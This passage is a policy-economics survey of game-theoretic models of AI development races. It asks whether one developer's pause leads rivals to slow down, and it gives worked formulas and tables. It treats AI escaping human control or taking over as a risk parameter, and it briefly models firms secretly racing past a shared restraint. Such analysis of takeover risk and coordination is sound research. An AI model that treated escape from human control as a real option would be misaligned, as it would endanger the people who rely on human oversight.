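The follower may also have reason to pause before the leader does. If it is going to lose anyway, it may as well lose to a leader that has had time to be careful. By stopping, the follower gives the leader room to pause, which lowers everyone's risk of the leader's AI escaping human control.

The case for the follower to pause depends on four conditions. The follower can't overtake the leader at present speeds. The leader won't slow down enough on its own to change that. The follower would rather live in a world run by the leader than see an AI take over. Finally, second place is worth nothing, because the first to cross some threshold gains decisive control. If all four hold, the follower gives up nothing by pausing, so even a small chance that the leader responds by slowing down is enough reason to pause.

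The three-step race partly supports this. A follower one step behind has a position worth nothing, so it loses nothing by leaving. The leader's average pace then falls from 1.7 steps per period to 1, because speed is expensive, but it still continues to the finish. It would stop altogether only if it had some concern for safety.

The argument is also much more fragile than it first appears. Suppose the follower values winning at 1, surviving and losing at L, and catastrophe at 0. Let D be the chance of catastrophe if nobody pauses. If the follower pauses, the leader does the same with probability q, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by X. If the follower races on, it has a chance w of winning (given that there is no catastrophe) and earns b from its research along the way. Pausing is better when

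q·X·L > (1 − D)·w·(1 − L) + b.

If L = 0.5, D = 0.2, X = 0.1 and q = 0.3, the left side is 0.015, and a follower with more than about a 4 percent chance of winning should keep racing even with b at zero. A follower that thinks catastrophe is much more likely (D = 0.5, X = 0.4) and gives the leader an even chance of responding should pause unless its chance of winning is above 40 percent. The follower's view of the danger therefore matters a great deal once it has any hope of winning, although it doesn't matter in the strict version of the argument.

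The condition about second place looks weakest for AI. A developer in second place still has customers, and a country in second place can still use its models for military and economic purposes, so the b in the formula is probably not small. A decisive threshold might exist later, but a follower would have to be confident of that before giving up present income for it.

The leader also has conditions for pausing. It must know if the follower restarts, it must be able to stay ahead if both resume, and there must be no new approach during the pause that would let the follower overtake it. The first two amount to the rule from the three-step race. If the follower can move at twice the leader's usual pace, the leader must detect a restart in less than half its raw lead, which is three and a half months for a seven-month lead. The third condition can hardly be guaranteed, and it gets harder to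 meet the longer the pause lasts. A leader could still accept a small risk of being overtaken in exchange for a large gain in safety.

When one of several followers stops, the next one simply takes its place. The leader gets room to pause when all of them have stopped, or when those still going are too far behind to threaten its lead.

A leader can make a follower's position hopeless by racing as hard as it can, but if the follower doesn't stop, the result is a faster race. A follower's pause therefore makes more sense as a response to an existing lead than as a reason for the leader to build one.

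### Paying the follower to stay out

If second place has some value, the leader may have to offer the follower something in exchange for giving it up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), also a preliminary draft, studies a bargain in which the follower stops its research and the leader shares older discoveries in return. Nobody enforces the bargain, but if either side cheats, both go back to racing.

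In their model, each discovery has everyday uses and might also be "transformative AI", which ends the race. Research can cause accidents that hurt both sides. If the everyday benefits are small, a follower that is very far behind stops without any bargain, which they call the Hopeless Laggard effect. If the benefits are larger, it keeps going however far behind it is. In one of their examples, a period of research costs the follower 1.25, including its own losses from accidents, and yields about 3.4 in everyday benefits even if it never wins.

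A bargain is then possible only within a certain range of gaps, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In that example, a follower one discovery behind refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking. At a gap of two, both sides accept. At three or more, the leader refuses because it no longer fears losing. When the follower is very distant, keeping one discovery to itself is worth about 8.6 to the leader, while the accidents that the follower would cause by racing lower the leader's payoff by only about 2.7. The effect depends on high stakes. If the penalty for losing were 1 instead of 4, the follower would accept a bargain at any gap, but the leader would never offer one.

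Paying the follower to pause sometimes works less well than sharing technology with it. The gap grows while the follower pauses, and once the follower is too far behind to return, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower can foresee this and refuses from the start. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the follower's threat to resume stays credible. The paper's historical parallel is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected to the first American and Soviet draft, and the two powers then added articles promising help with civilian nuclear technology.

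The bargain gives the follower a reason to pause but makes it harder for the leader to pause. The leader shares one old discovery for each new one it makes. If it stops making discoveries, it must either stop sharing, which weakens the follower's reason to stay out of the race, or keep sharing and let its lead shrink. A leader two discoveries ahead could share two before it had nothing left to offer, and after the first the follower would already be close enough to prefer racing.

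## One firm stops while both face a shared risk of disaster

If research can cause a disaster that ruins every developer, a firm may want to stop even while it is winning, as long as its rival stops too.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early model of this kind. Each developer decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the chance of disaster depends on the developers' capabilities, the enmity between them and what they know about each other. The model can show how a race erodes safety, but because each developer chooses only once, it can't show how a rival would respond after seeing another developer pause.

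### When a rival would rather slow down too

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, reduces the rival's decision to one inequality. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into limiting risks. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The winner receives A and the loser B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

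A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off at the baseline. If the gain is smaller than c, each country prefers the baseline as long as the other also chooses it, so they face a coordination problem.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, so that accelerating alone gains 12. The table gives a country's expected payoff.

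| Own choice | Rival at baseline, c = 8 | Rival accelerates, c = 8 | Rival at baseline, c = 20 | Rival accelerates, c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 50 | 70 | 38 |
| Accelerate | 74 | 62 | 62 | 50 |

The countries in this model choose at the same time, but the payoffs also show what would happen if one slowed down first and the other could see it. When c is 20, the rival gets 70 by slowing down too and only 62 by accelerating, so it slows down. When c is 8, it gets 74 by accelerating, so it keeps accelerating, and the country that slowed down drops from 62 to 50. The danger stays the same, because the model assumes that one accelerating country is enough to cause the full cost.

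Repeating the game can make restraint possible even when c is 8. Suppose AGI may arrive in any round, and each country stays at the baseline until the other accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. A country that accelerates first gains 4 if AGI arrives in that same round. If AGI doesn't arrive, it loses 8, because the race is now worth 62 to it instead of 70. Ignoring what the countries earn before AGI arrives, restraint holds as long as AGI has less than a two-thirds chance of arriving within the round. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice acceleration and respond to it, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly.

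### Why the rival matches a late stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race that becomes more dangerous as it goes on. Two firms start with equally advanced technology and improve it at the same steady speed until they stop, which is permanent. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built, though its rival's further progress reduces those earnings. While either firm is still developing, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can occur at a hazard rate λ, which depends only on how advanced the frontier is. This hazard disappears once both have stopped.

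Write π(a, b) for a firm's yearly profit when its own technology has had a years of development and its rival's has had b. Suppose the rival has already stopped. If the firm develops for a moment longer, it raises all its future profits by a certain proportion, and it also risks losing all of them. The discount rate affects both sides equally and drops out. The firm should therefore stop once the hazard rate is as large as the proportional profit gain from further scaling. For two firms that are level, this happens at the time t when

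λ(t) = ∂ log π(a, b)/∂a, with a = b = t.

Suppose both firms are still developing when they reach this threshold. If one stops, the other stops at once, because further development is no longer worth the risk to a firm developing alone. Each firm can therefore stop at the threshold knowing that its rival will too. If it continues instead, the best it can hope for is that its rival stays where it is, and even then the extra profit doesn't make up for the extra danger, so neither firm goes past the threshold.

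Each firm now wants to stop if and only if the other does, as in the RAND model with a high c. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In this part of the race, the firms wouldn't need an enforceable agreement as long as each could see the other stop and trusted it to be rational.

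### Why an early stop achieves little

An example shows how much the timing matters. Profits are separable, meaning that a firm's gain from its own research doesn't depend on its rival's progress. Each year of a firm's own development raises its profits by 10 percent, and each year of its rival's development lowers them by 5 percent (as continuous rates, so π = e^(0.10a − 0.05b)). The hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year, so it reaches the 10 percent profit gain in year 10.

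If one firm stops in year 6, its rival compares a 6 percent hazard with a 10 percent gain and continues until year 10, as it would have done anyway.

| | Both stop in year 10 | One firm stops in year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Final frontier, in years of development | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of disaster between years 6 and 10 | 27% | 27% |
| Final profit of the firm that stops early (1 at the start) | 1.65 | 1.11 |
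| Final profit of its rival | 1.65 | 2.01 |

The early stopper gives up a third of its final profit and makes nobody safer.

Both firms would prefer to stop together in year 5. If both advance, each gains 10 percent a year from its own work and loses 5 percent to the other's, and from year 5 the hazard exceeds that net gain. But neither firm can start a joint stop that early, because the other wouldn't follow. The example is a prisoner's dilemma between years 5 and 10 and a coordination problem from year 10 onwards. Even with perfect visibility, the firms run a 39 percent risk of disaster before they stop. They accept this risk because they would lose only their profits in a disaster. A firm that also cared about everybody else's losses would stop sooner.

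If profits depend on market share, one firm's early stop leads its rival to stop somewhat earlier too. Suppose a year of development adds 5 percent to the value of a firm's product and another 5 percent by winning customers, as long as the firms are level. After one firm stops in year 6, the other's share grows past half and it has fewer customers left to win. Under a share formula that Fudenberg and Koh use, the second firm stops after about 9.2 years instead of 10, and the chance of disaster after year 6 falls from 27 to about 22 percent. When market share depends very steeply on who is ahead, Fudenberg and Koh find equilibria in which one firm stops first and the other follows later, both before the threshold.

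An early stop could also make the rival race for longer. The models so far assume that the danger depends only on the most advanced technology. If each firm's research adds to the danger separately, one firm's stop makes continuing safer for the other, and Fudenberg and Koh suspect this could embolden the remaining firm. In the separable example, a firm that faced only its own half of the hazard after its rival stopped would continue until year 20.

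Their result also depends on danger ending when development does. If the systems already built stay dangerous, a firm can't escape the existing hazard by stopping. It can only avoid an increase, and it stops only if the profit gain is no larger than

λ′/(r + λ),

where λ′ is the yearly increase in the hazard and r is the discount rate. With a discount rate of 6 percent, this comes to 6.25 percent in year 10, which is less than the 10 percent gain. In fact, a firm in the example that has got past year 4 never stops, because the danger it already lives with leaves it less and less to lose. For this reason a visible stop seems more likely to bring a matching stop if the main fear is an accident while training a new model than if it is misuse of models already on sale.

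### When news of a stop travels slowly

The matching argument depends on the rival seeing the stop immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where the news arrives after a random delay. Until it arrives, the rival keeps advancing, so the stopped firm loses ground and the danger continues.

They simplify by keeping the hazard constant at a level above the profit gain. Suppose it is 12 percent, with the other numbers as before. Measured in years of current profit, racing forever is worth 7.7 to each firm and stopping together is worth 16.7. Stopping alone is worth 4.3 if the rival never notices, but 14.4 if it notices after one year on average and then stops. Writing α for the 10 percent gain and β for the 5 percent loss, a firm is willing to stop first if the average delay is shorter than

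(λ − α + β)/(r·α),

which is 0.07/0.006, or about 11.7 years. If the delay is longer, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would do better by changing its plan alone. (Stopping together can be an equilibrium too.)

The formula contains only rates, so the 11.7-year limit, which may seem far too long for AI, would fall to just under a year if profits, danger and discounting all moved twelve times as fast. More danger also makes the firms tolerate a longer delay, because it lowers the value of racing forever more than the value of stopping first.

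With a shorter delay, both firms eventually stop, but each would still prefer to stop second, because the second firm gets a little further ahead before it has to stop. Each may therefore wait a while for the other to stop, which carries the frontier past the threshold. The advantage of stopping second shrinks as the delay gets shorter, so when the delay is short enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to it.

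### When a firm doubts that its rival will ever stop

A firm may also suspect that its rival will keep developing no matter what it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival a "crazy type", though a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary would behave the same way. The firm's trust is the probability it assigns to its rival being rational.

Trust matters differently for the two ways in which firms can stop. They can stop together on a date that both expect, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when the news arrives. For a given delay in the news, each way needs a minimum level of trust. If stopping together needs less trust than stopping first, there are three zones:

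- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- With intermediate trust, rational firms may stop together, but they may also race forever, since neither is willing to go first.
- With high trust, a firm would rather stop first than race forever. Some risk of endless racing remains, because each may still wait for the other, but it falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational.

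Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it makes stopping together harder. When detection is fast, a firm loses little by racing past the agreed date until it sees that its rival has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops.

The table applies their formulas to the example with a 12 percent hazard. The last column is for a firm that is 65 percent sure its rival is rational.

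| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Outcome with 65% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 64% | 90% | Rational firms stop together or race forever |
| 8 years | 67% | 77% | They race forever |
| 5 years | 74% | 58% | At most a 57% chance that they race forever |
| 1 year | 92% | 33% | At most a 7% chance that they race forever |

Cutting the delay from ten years to eight ends the joint stop without making it worthwhile for either firm to stop first. Cutting it to five does make stopping first worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, while a large one would help. Better monitoring also can't fully replace trust. With these numbers, the firms race forever if trust is below about 27 percent, even when news is instant.

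Nobody has measured this kind of trust, so it is hard to say which zone real developers are in. The model suggests that proof of a pause isn't enough by itself. A firm that proves it has stopped shows its rival that it is rational, but it had to stop before learning whether its rival was rational too.

### Pauses that a firm can reverse

A laboratory that pauses training can usually start again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose any research speed, from zero to a maximum, at any time. Their model also has a safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, which rises at a fixed fraction of the maximum research speed. There is no risk of disaster while the capability frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, the risk is positive and may grow with the gap between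 them, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

The analysis compares two ways of playing this game. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, two level firms race up to the safety threshold and then advance only as fast as the threshold does. If they are moderately above it, both pause and wait. If one firm is ahead, the follower runs at full speed until it catches up, while the leader does whatever serves it best, which is often to slow down or stop until the firms are level.

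In the pacing profile, cooperation starts with the leader pausing while the follower keeps racing to catch up. The follower's research adds nothing to the danger, which depends only on the most advanced model, and each step raises the follower's profits. If the follower moved more slowly, the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to pause. The follower's effort during the pause is therefore poor evidence that it has refused to cooperate. The relevant evidence is whether it slows down after catching up.

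In one of their examples, a leader with a small lead is exactly at the safety threshold and advances only as fast as safety does until the follower catches up. Slowing down is worth 0.370 times the leader's initial profit flow if both firms then keep to the safe pace, but only 0.340 if the follower keeps racing and the leader joins it. Against a follower that keeps racing, the leader would have done better not to slow down, which is worth 0.345. The leader loses its whole lead in both cases, so it has to judge in advance what the follower will do months or years later.

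### How much danger it takes

The danger determines which of the two profiles can last. This example keeps the earlier 10 percent gain and 5 percent loss. It assumes that safety advances at half the maximum research speed and that the hazard jumps to a constant level as soon as the frontier passes the safety threshold.

When two evenly matched firms race, their profits grow by 5 percent a year, compared with 2.5 percent at the safe pace. Racing therefore adds 2.5 points of growth but brings the hazard of disaster, so both firms are better off slowing down together if the hazard is above 2.5 percent. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 5 points, half of its own 10 percent growth, so it will slow down voluntarily only if the hazard is above 5 percent.

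| Hazard above the safety threshold | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% a year | Racing only |
| 2.5% to 5% | Racing and pacing |
| Above 5% | Pacing only |

The two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety as a fraction of maximum research speed. When the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same to the firms.

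Between 2.5 and 5 percent, a leader facing the same danger may find a slowdown worthwhile or ruinous, depending only on what it expects its rival to do. Above 5 percent, a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never would, because the period of safety is worth more than the ground it loses. Below 2.5 percent, each firm prefers racing to joint restraint, even if both threaten to race forever after any breach.

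Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If safety advanced at 80 percent of the maximum research speed instead of half, they would fall to 1 and 2 percent, because the firms would give up less growth by keeping to the safe pace. The model holds the rate of safety progress fixed, so a pause gives safety research more time but no extra staff or computing power. If developers moved those resources into safety during a pause, restraint would presumably be easier to sustain than in the model.

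Firms may also be too far past the safety threshold to choose a pause. With a hazard of 4 percent and a discount rate of 6 percent, two equally advanced firms pause only if the frontier is less than about 3.1 years of full-speed research above the threshold. At that distance, safety takes 6.2 years to catch up, during which the danger continues and profits do not grow. If the frontier is further ahead, both firms prefer to race, although they would have kept to the safe pace if they had started at the threshold.

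### When a rival can't see the best models

This game depends on each firm knowing how capable the other's systems are, but developers don't show rivals every model they build. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, and let rivals see a model only once it is deployed. A firm that has promised restraint can then race in secret for the length of the lag. If safety advances at half speed, a one-year lag lets the firm build a half-year lead before its rival can respond. The lead remains even if the rival then races too.

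Pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough to make this kind of cheating unprofitable. In the example, the longest tolerable lag is about 14 months when the hazard is 2.6 percent a year, 6 years when it is 3 percent and 22 years when it is 4 percent. Above 5 percent, pacing lasts however long the lag is. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

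A developer can shorten the lag without releasing anything. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that it let an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, work inside the company and report on its internal progress. Longer release delays would lengthen the lag unless somebody reported on the unreleased systems. The model assumes that a system earns money and creates danger only after deployment, which fits misuse by customers better than an accident inside a laboratory. If undeployed systems are also dangerous, a firm that races in secret faces more risk while it does so. That should make cheating less attractive to the firm, but worse for everyone else.

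### Firms that see the danger differently

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume two firms that have identical payoffs and know the hazard. The matching argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms if they all see each stop immediately, but the results on slow news and distrust are for two firms.

Nobody knows the hazard of frontier AI research, and developers disagree about it in public. This disagreement changes which firm has to stop first. In the separable example, where the hazard rises by one point a year, suppose one firm thinks it rises by only 0.8 points. Left alone, this firm would carry on until year 12.5. If the more worried firm stops in year 10, the other carries on, and the danger continues for another two and a half years. But if the less worried firm stops in year 10, the more worried one stops at once too. The less worried firm prefers this to carrying on, because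 even by its own estimate the hazard is 8 percent, and two firms racing together gain only 5. So both stop in year 10, provided each knows what the other believes.

A wider disagreement delays the stop. If the less worried firm thinks the hazard rises by 0.4 points a year, it doesn't prefer a joint stop until year 12.5. If it sees no danger, it never stops. Unequal payoffs have a similar effect, because a firm whose profits grow faster also has more reason to carry on alone. In this race, a rival is therefore least likely to match a pause by the developer that worries most about disaster.

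## One of three AI laboratories slows down

When one of three laboratories pauses, the other two still compete with each other. Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models this case numerically. In the model, three equal laboratories each have their own chips and compete for a commercial prize, and all three lose everything if any one of them causes a catastrophe.

### The takeoff period

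The race in Gan's model runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. During this "takeoff period", AI does a growing part of the research on its own successors. A laboratory at full speed uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Research speed rises with the square root of research compute. With the same compute, the AI at the end of the period does research ten times as fast as the AI at the start, so a laboratory makes the second half of the progress in about three months.

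Each laboratory picks one research share, x, and keeps it for the whole period. It finishes after T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x)·(2^(18/12) − 1).

Cutting the share from 50 to 10 percent delays the finish from 18 months to 28, and cutting it to 0.06 percent delays the finish to 69 months. The delays are proportionally smaller than the cuts because each laboratory's stock of chips doubles every six months. After 69 months, 0.06 percent of that stock provides more compute than all the chips the laboratory had at the start.

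Models already in use can cause a catastrophe in any month, and each step to a stronger model adds its own risk. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. A month's delay gives safety research more time but also extends exposure to existing models by a month. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard the value of a month. At 50 percent research, the extra knowledge removes about 10.8 percentage points of cumulative hazard and the extra exposure adds about 2.6, which leaves a value of roughly 8.3 percent. The value is lower for slower laboratories, because safety research has already removed most of the hazard.

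### The hurdle for a month's delay

A laboratory's expected payoff is

U = e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (B + Πp).

H is the cumulative hazard from all the laboratories, so e^(−H) is the chance that no catastrophe happens. The discount rate r is 0.25 percent a month. B is the assured stake, which a surviving laboratory keeps whoever wins. Π is the prize, and p is the laboratory's chance of winning it, which depends only on the gaps between finishing dates. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5.

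Suppose one of N level laboratories considers finishing a month later. It causes one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the delay lowers cumulative hazard by V/N, where V is the value of a month. The delay costs it r in discounting. It also lowers its chance of winning by κp(1 − p), which costs κΠp(1 − p)/(B + Πp) as a fraction of what it expects to earn. With p = 1/N, this fraction equals κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Multiplying the costs and the benefit by N gives the condition for accepting the delay:

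V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three laboratories and a prize worth half the industry's value, the right side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. A common rule delays all the laboratories equally, so their odds of winning don't change, and it takes all of the hazard into account. The hurdle therefore falls to r, or 0.25 percent a month.

A common rule that served the laboratories' joint interests would cut research to 0.06 percent of compute and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent, but development would take nearly six years. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

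### When the other laboratories slow down too

As in the patent race, the question is whether a pause makes a rival speed up or slow down, though it takes a different form here. The logarithm of the payoff is −H − rT + ln(B + Πp). The pausing laboratory's hazard is a separate term in H, so the pause affects a rival's choice only through p.

For each month a rival saves, the prize adds κq to its log payoff, where

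q = Πp(1 − p)/(B + Πp).

When one laboratory slows down, p rises for the others, which changes q in two ways. A month's head start shifts a laboratory's chance of winning most when that chance is one half. A rival whose chance rises from a third towards a half therefore gets more from each month it saves. But it also has more to lose in a catastrophe, so the same gain is worth less to it in proportion. The derivative of q has the sign of B(1 − 2p) − Πp². Setting p = 1/N shows that rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if

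Π/B > N(N − 2),

and by speeding up if the prize is smaller than that. A complete stop has a different threshold. If it takes the pausing laboratory out of the contest, each rival's chance rises from 1/N to 1/(N − 1). Comparing q at these two values gives a threshold of N² − 3N + 1.

| Number of laboratories | Prize above which rivals slow after a small cut | Prize above which rivals slow after a complete stop |
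|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any prize | Any prize |
| 3 | 3 times the assured stake | 1 times |
| 4 | 8 times | 5 times |
| 5 | 15 times | 11 times |

When two equally matched laboratories compete, each has an even chance of winning. If one slows down, the contest becomes lopsided and the other eases off. The more laboratories there are, the further below an even chance each one starts. A pause by one then moves the others closer to an even chance, which makes speed more valuable to them, unless the prize is so large that the fear of losing it outweighs this effect. The others are therefore more likely to offset a pause when there are more competitors.

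If the prize is three times the assured stake and one of four laboratories stops, the hurdle for the other three rises from 10.6 to 11 percent a month, so they would want to speed up. In Gan's calibration they couldn't, because the four laboratories were already putting 95 percent of their compute into research, the most available after the safety share.

If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, rivals would fully offset one laboratory's slowdown. All would work from one shared frontier, so none could get ahead. Gan finds that they would then slow to the pace of the common rule. But this result determines only their average research share, so if one laboratory stopped contributing, the others would gain by replacing all of its research.

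### One laboratory nearly stops

In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly three times the assured stake, which is the threshold for three laboratories. If one laboratory makes a very small cut, the other two therefore don't respond. A larger cut does slow them, because with this prize q is highest when a laboratory's chance of winning is one third, and any change in that chance lowers q.

The table combines the reported research shares and risks with expected payoffs from the formula above, in units of the assured stake.

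| Research share of the laboratory that cuts | Research share of the other two | Chance of catastrophe | Same share for all three | Payoff to the laboratory that cuts | Payoff to each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no cut) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 0.38 | 1.01 |

When one laboratory nearly stops, the others cut the share of compute they use for research from 50 to 35 percent. They finish after about 20 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the one the common rule achieves.

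Most of this reduction would occur even if the rivals did not respond. The pausing laboratory had caused a third of the hazard, and removing nearly all of that third lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 61 percent. The rivals' slowdown lowers it by another 4 percentage points. If the danger depended only on the most advanced laboratory, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, a pause would help only by slowing the others.

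A near-halt cuts the pausing laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33 percent to about 1 percent and lowers its payoff by a fifth. Each rival's payoff more than doubles, even though both rivals do less research. On these numbers, a deep slowdown that cuts the laboratory's research to 10 percent would remove some danger and barely lower its payoff, because the lower risk nearly makes up for the lost chance at the prize. All three laboratories would still do far better under the common rule, with a payoff of about 1.6 each.

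### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes four of the main inputs from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress. The example has three frontier companies, a takeoff of 1.5 years at full speed, and a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which regulation based on outside risk assessments lowers to about 40 percent. These numbers are given "for the sake of example". Gan then assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would also lower the chance from 75 to 40 percent, and infers from this how productive safety research is.

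Other inputs are assumptions, including the size of the prize, the square-root rule for research and the 50 percent research share. The strength of the contest, κ, is the value at which three racing laboratories choose that 50 percent share. The 8.3 percent hurdle follows from assuming that laboratories race this hard, so it is not evidence that they do.

This way of setting κ fails in several cases. One is a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, for which no value of κ makes 50 percent research an equilibrium. A shorter takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk. With a nine-month takeoff, exposure cancels more than half the benefit of a month of safety research. A laboratory whose rivals stay at 50 percent would then prefer to slow almost to zero or race at the limit. Gan cites median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for this period, so a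 takeoff short enough to cause this failure is well within the plausible range.

The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because the laboratories would then race harder than 50 percent even without a prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, although they don't ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff. If safety research achieved nothing, a month's delay would only add exposure, and the laboratories wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

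Even where the model can be fitted, the rivals' predicted response depends heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe. Gan also calibrates the model to a 25 percent chance. The racing hurdle is then only 1.7 percent a month, which implies that a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds by 1.12. A laboratory that slowed to the common-rule pace would finish about two and a half years after the others and still have a 27 percent chance of winning the prize. Its rivals would have almost no reason to change their research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 25 percent to about 19 percent, almost entirely because the pausing laboratory itself would create less hazard.

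### A pause with a return date

The laboratories in this model can't stop and restart, because each keeps one research share throughout. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a single laboratory that can change its shares over time, under a regulator that promises limits on both danger and delay. That model represents the rival only as a deadline. No milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

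In one plan that can keep both promises, the laboratory does only safety research for the first year, then follows the full-speed schedule for capability research a year late. By then it has four times as many chips, so capability research takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. If safety research is roughly 70 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, this plan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent.

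A 12-month deadline is of little use for judging domestic competitors, who may be level with the pausing laboratory. In the baseline contest, finishing a year after two level rivals cuts a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33 to 17 percent. It can recover some of this loss by using its additional chips for speed instead of safety. The takeoff formula implies that a laboratory that halts capability research for the first 12 months, then returns to a 50 percent share, finishes after about 23 months. The halt delays it by only five months, and its chance of winning falls to 25 percent if the others don't respond. The same halt starting in month 15 would delay it by nearly 11 months, because little research is left to speed up afterwards.

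### Chips, staff and customers that move to rivals

The analysis so far assumes that the pause leaves the rivals' resources unchanged. In practice, a laboratory that stops training may buy fewer chips and lose researchers and customers, and its rivals may gain some of those chips, researchers and customers.

For chips, the share that others take up depends on how supply and demand respond to the price. Let Q be total chip production and R the number that other buyers take. The elasticity of supply, σ, is the percentage by which production falls when the price drops by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which the other buyers' purchases then rise. If the pausing laboratory buys Δ fewer chips, the price falls by some fraction z until lower production and higher purchases together absorb the cut:

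z(σQ + ηR) = Δ.

The other buyers take ηRz of these chips, so the share they take up is

ηR/(σQ + ηR).

To find the share that goes to competing laboratories, replace R in the numerator with their purchases alone.

In an invented example, the pausing laboratory buys 20 of every 100 chips, its two competitors together buy 40 and everyone else buys 40. The elasticity of demand is 1, and that of supply is only 0.2 because a chip factory can't change its output much in a few months. If the laboratory buys slightly fewer chips, its competitors take up 40/(0.2 × 100 + 1 × 80), or 40 percent, of the cut. Other buyers take up another 40 percent, and the remaining 20 percent are not made. If the laboratory stops buying altogether and the elasticities stay constant, the price falls by 17 percent and the competitors take up 41 percent. Over several years, manufacturers can adjust their plants, so supply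 is more elastic. With a supply elasticity of 2, the competitors would take up only 14 percent of a small cut. Competitors may therefore take up a larger share of the released chips during a short pause than during a long one.

If chips are scarce and the seller rations them at a fixed price, the next buyer in the queue takes any chips the pausing laboratory gives up, regardless of the elasticities.

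With the 40 percent share, each competitor would end up with about 20 percent more chips. If it still used 35 percent of its chips for research, it would do as much research as 42 percent of its old stock allowed, which would cancel about half of its slowdown. In Gan's model, however, it would lower the share to 29 percent and do the same amount of research as before, because the payoff excludes revenue from customers and compute never limits research below the 95 percent ceiling. Real developers care about revenue, so cheaper chips would probably lead them to do more research.

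Cheaper chips could also affect the safety of rivals' AI systems. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), find that safety falls as compute gets cheaper if the effort needed to make a system safe rises steeply enough with its performance. They also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the race safer, because that developer then has enough resources both to win and to be careful. The effect on safety may therefore depend as much on who receives the released chips as on how many are released.

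The supply of experienced researchers is more fixed than that of chips, at least for a few years. With a supply elasticity near zero, other employers hire almost everyone who leaves the pausing laboratory, and those people bring knowledge of its methods. The laboratory can limit this by moving researchers to safety work, though some will probably leave because they want to build frontier models.

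The pausing laboratory can also keep its chips and use them to serve its own customers, as the AI Futures Project points out. In the three-laboratory model, moving all its research compute to customers would raise the portion serving them from 45 to 95 percent of the laboratory's compute, and would raise the three laboratories' combined supply to customers by 37 percent. That would lower prices and leave the rivals with less revenue to spend on research. The advantage would shrink during a long pause as the laboratory's models aged and customers left for newer ones.

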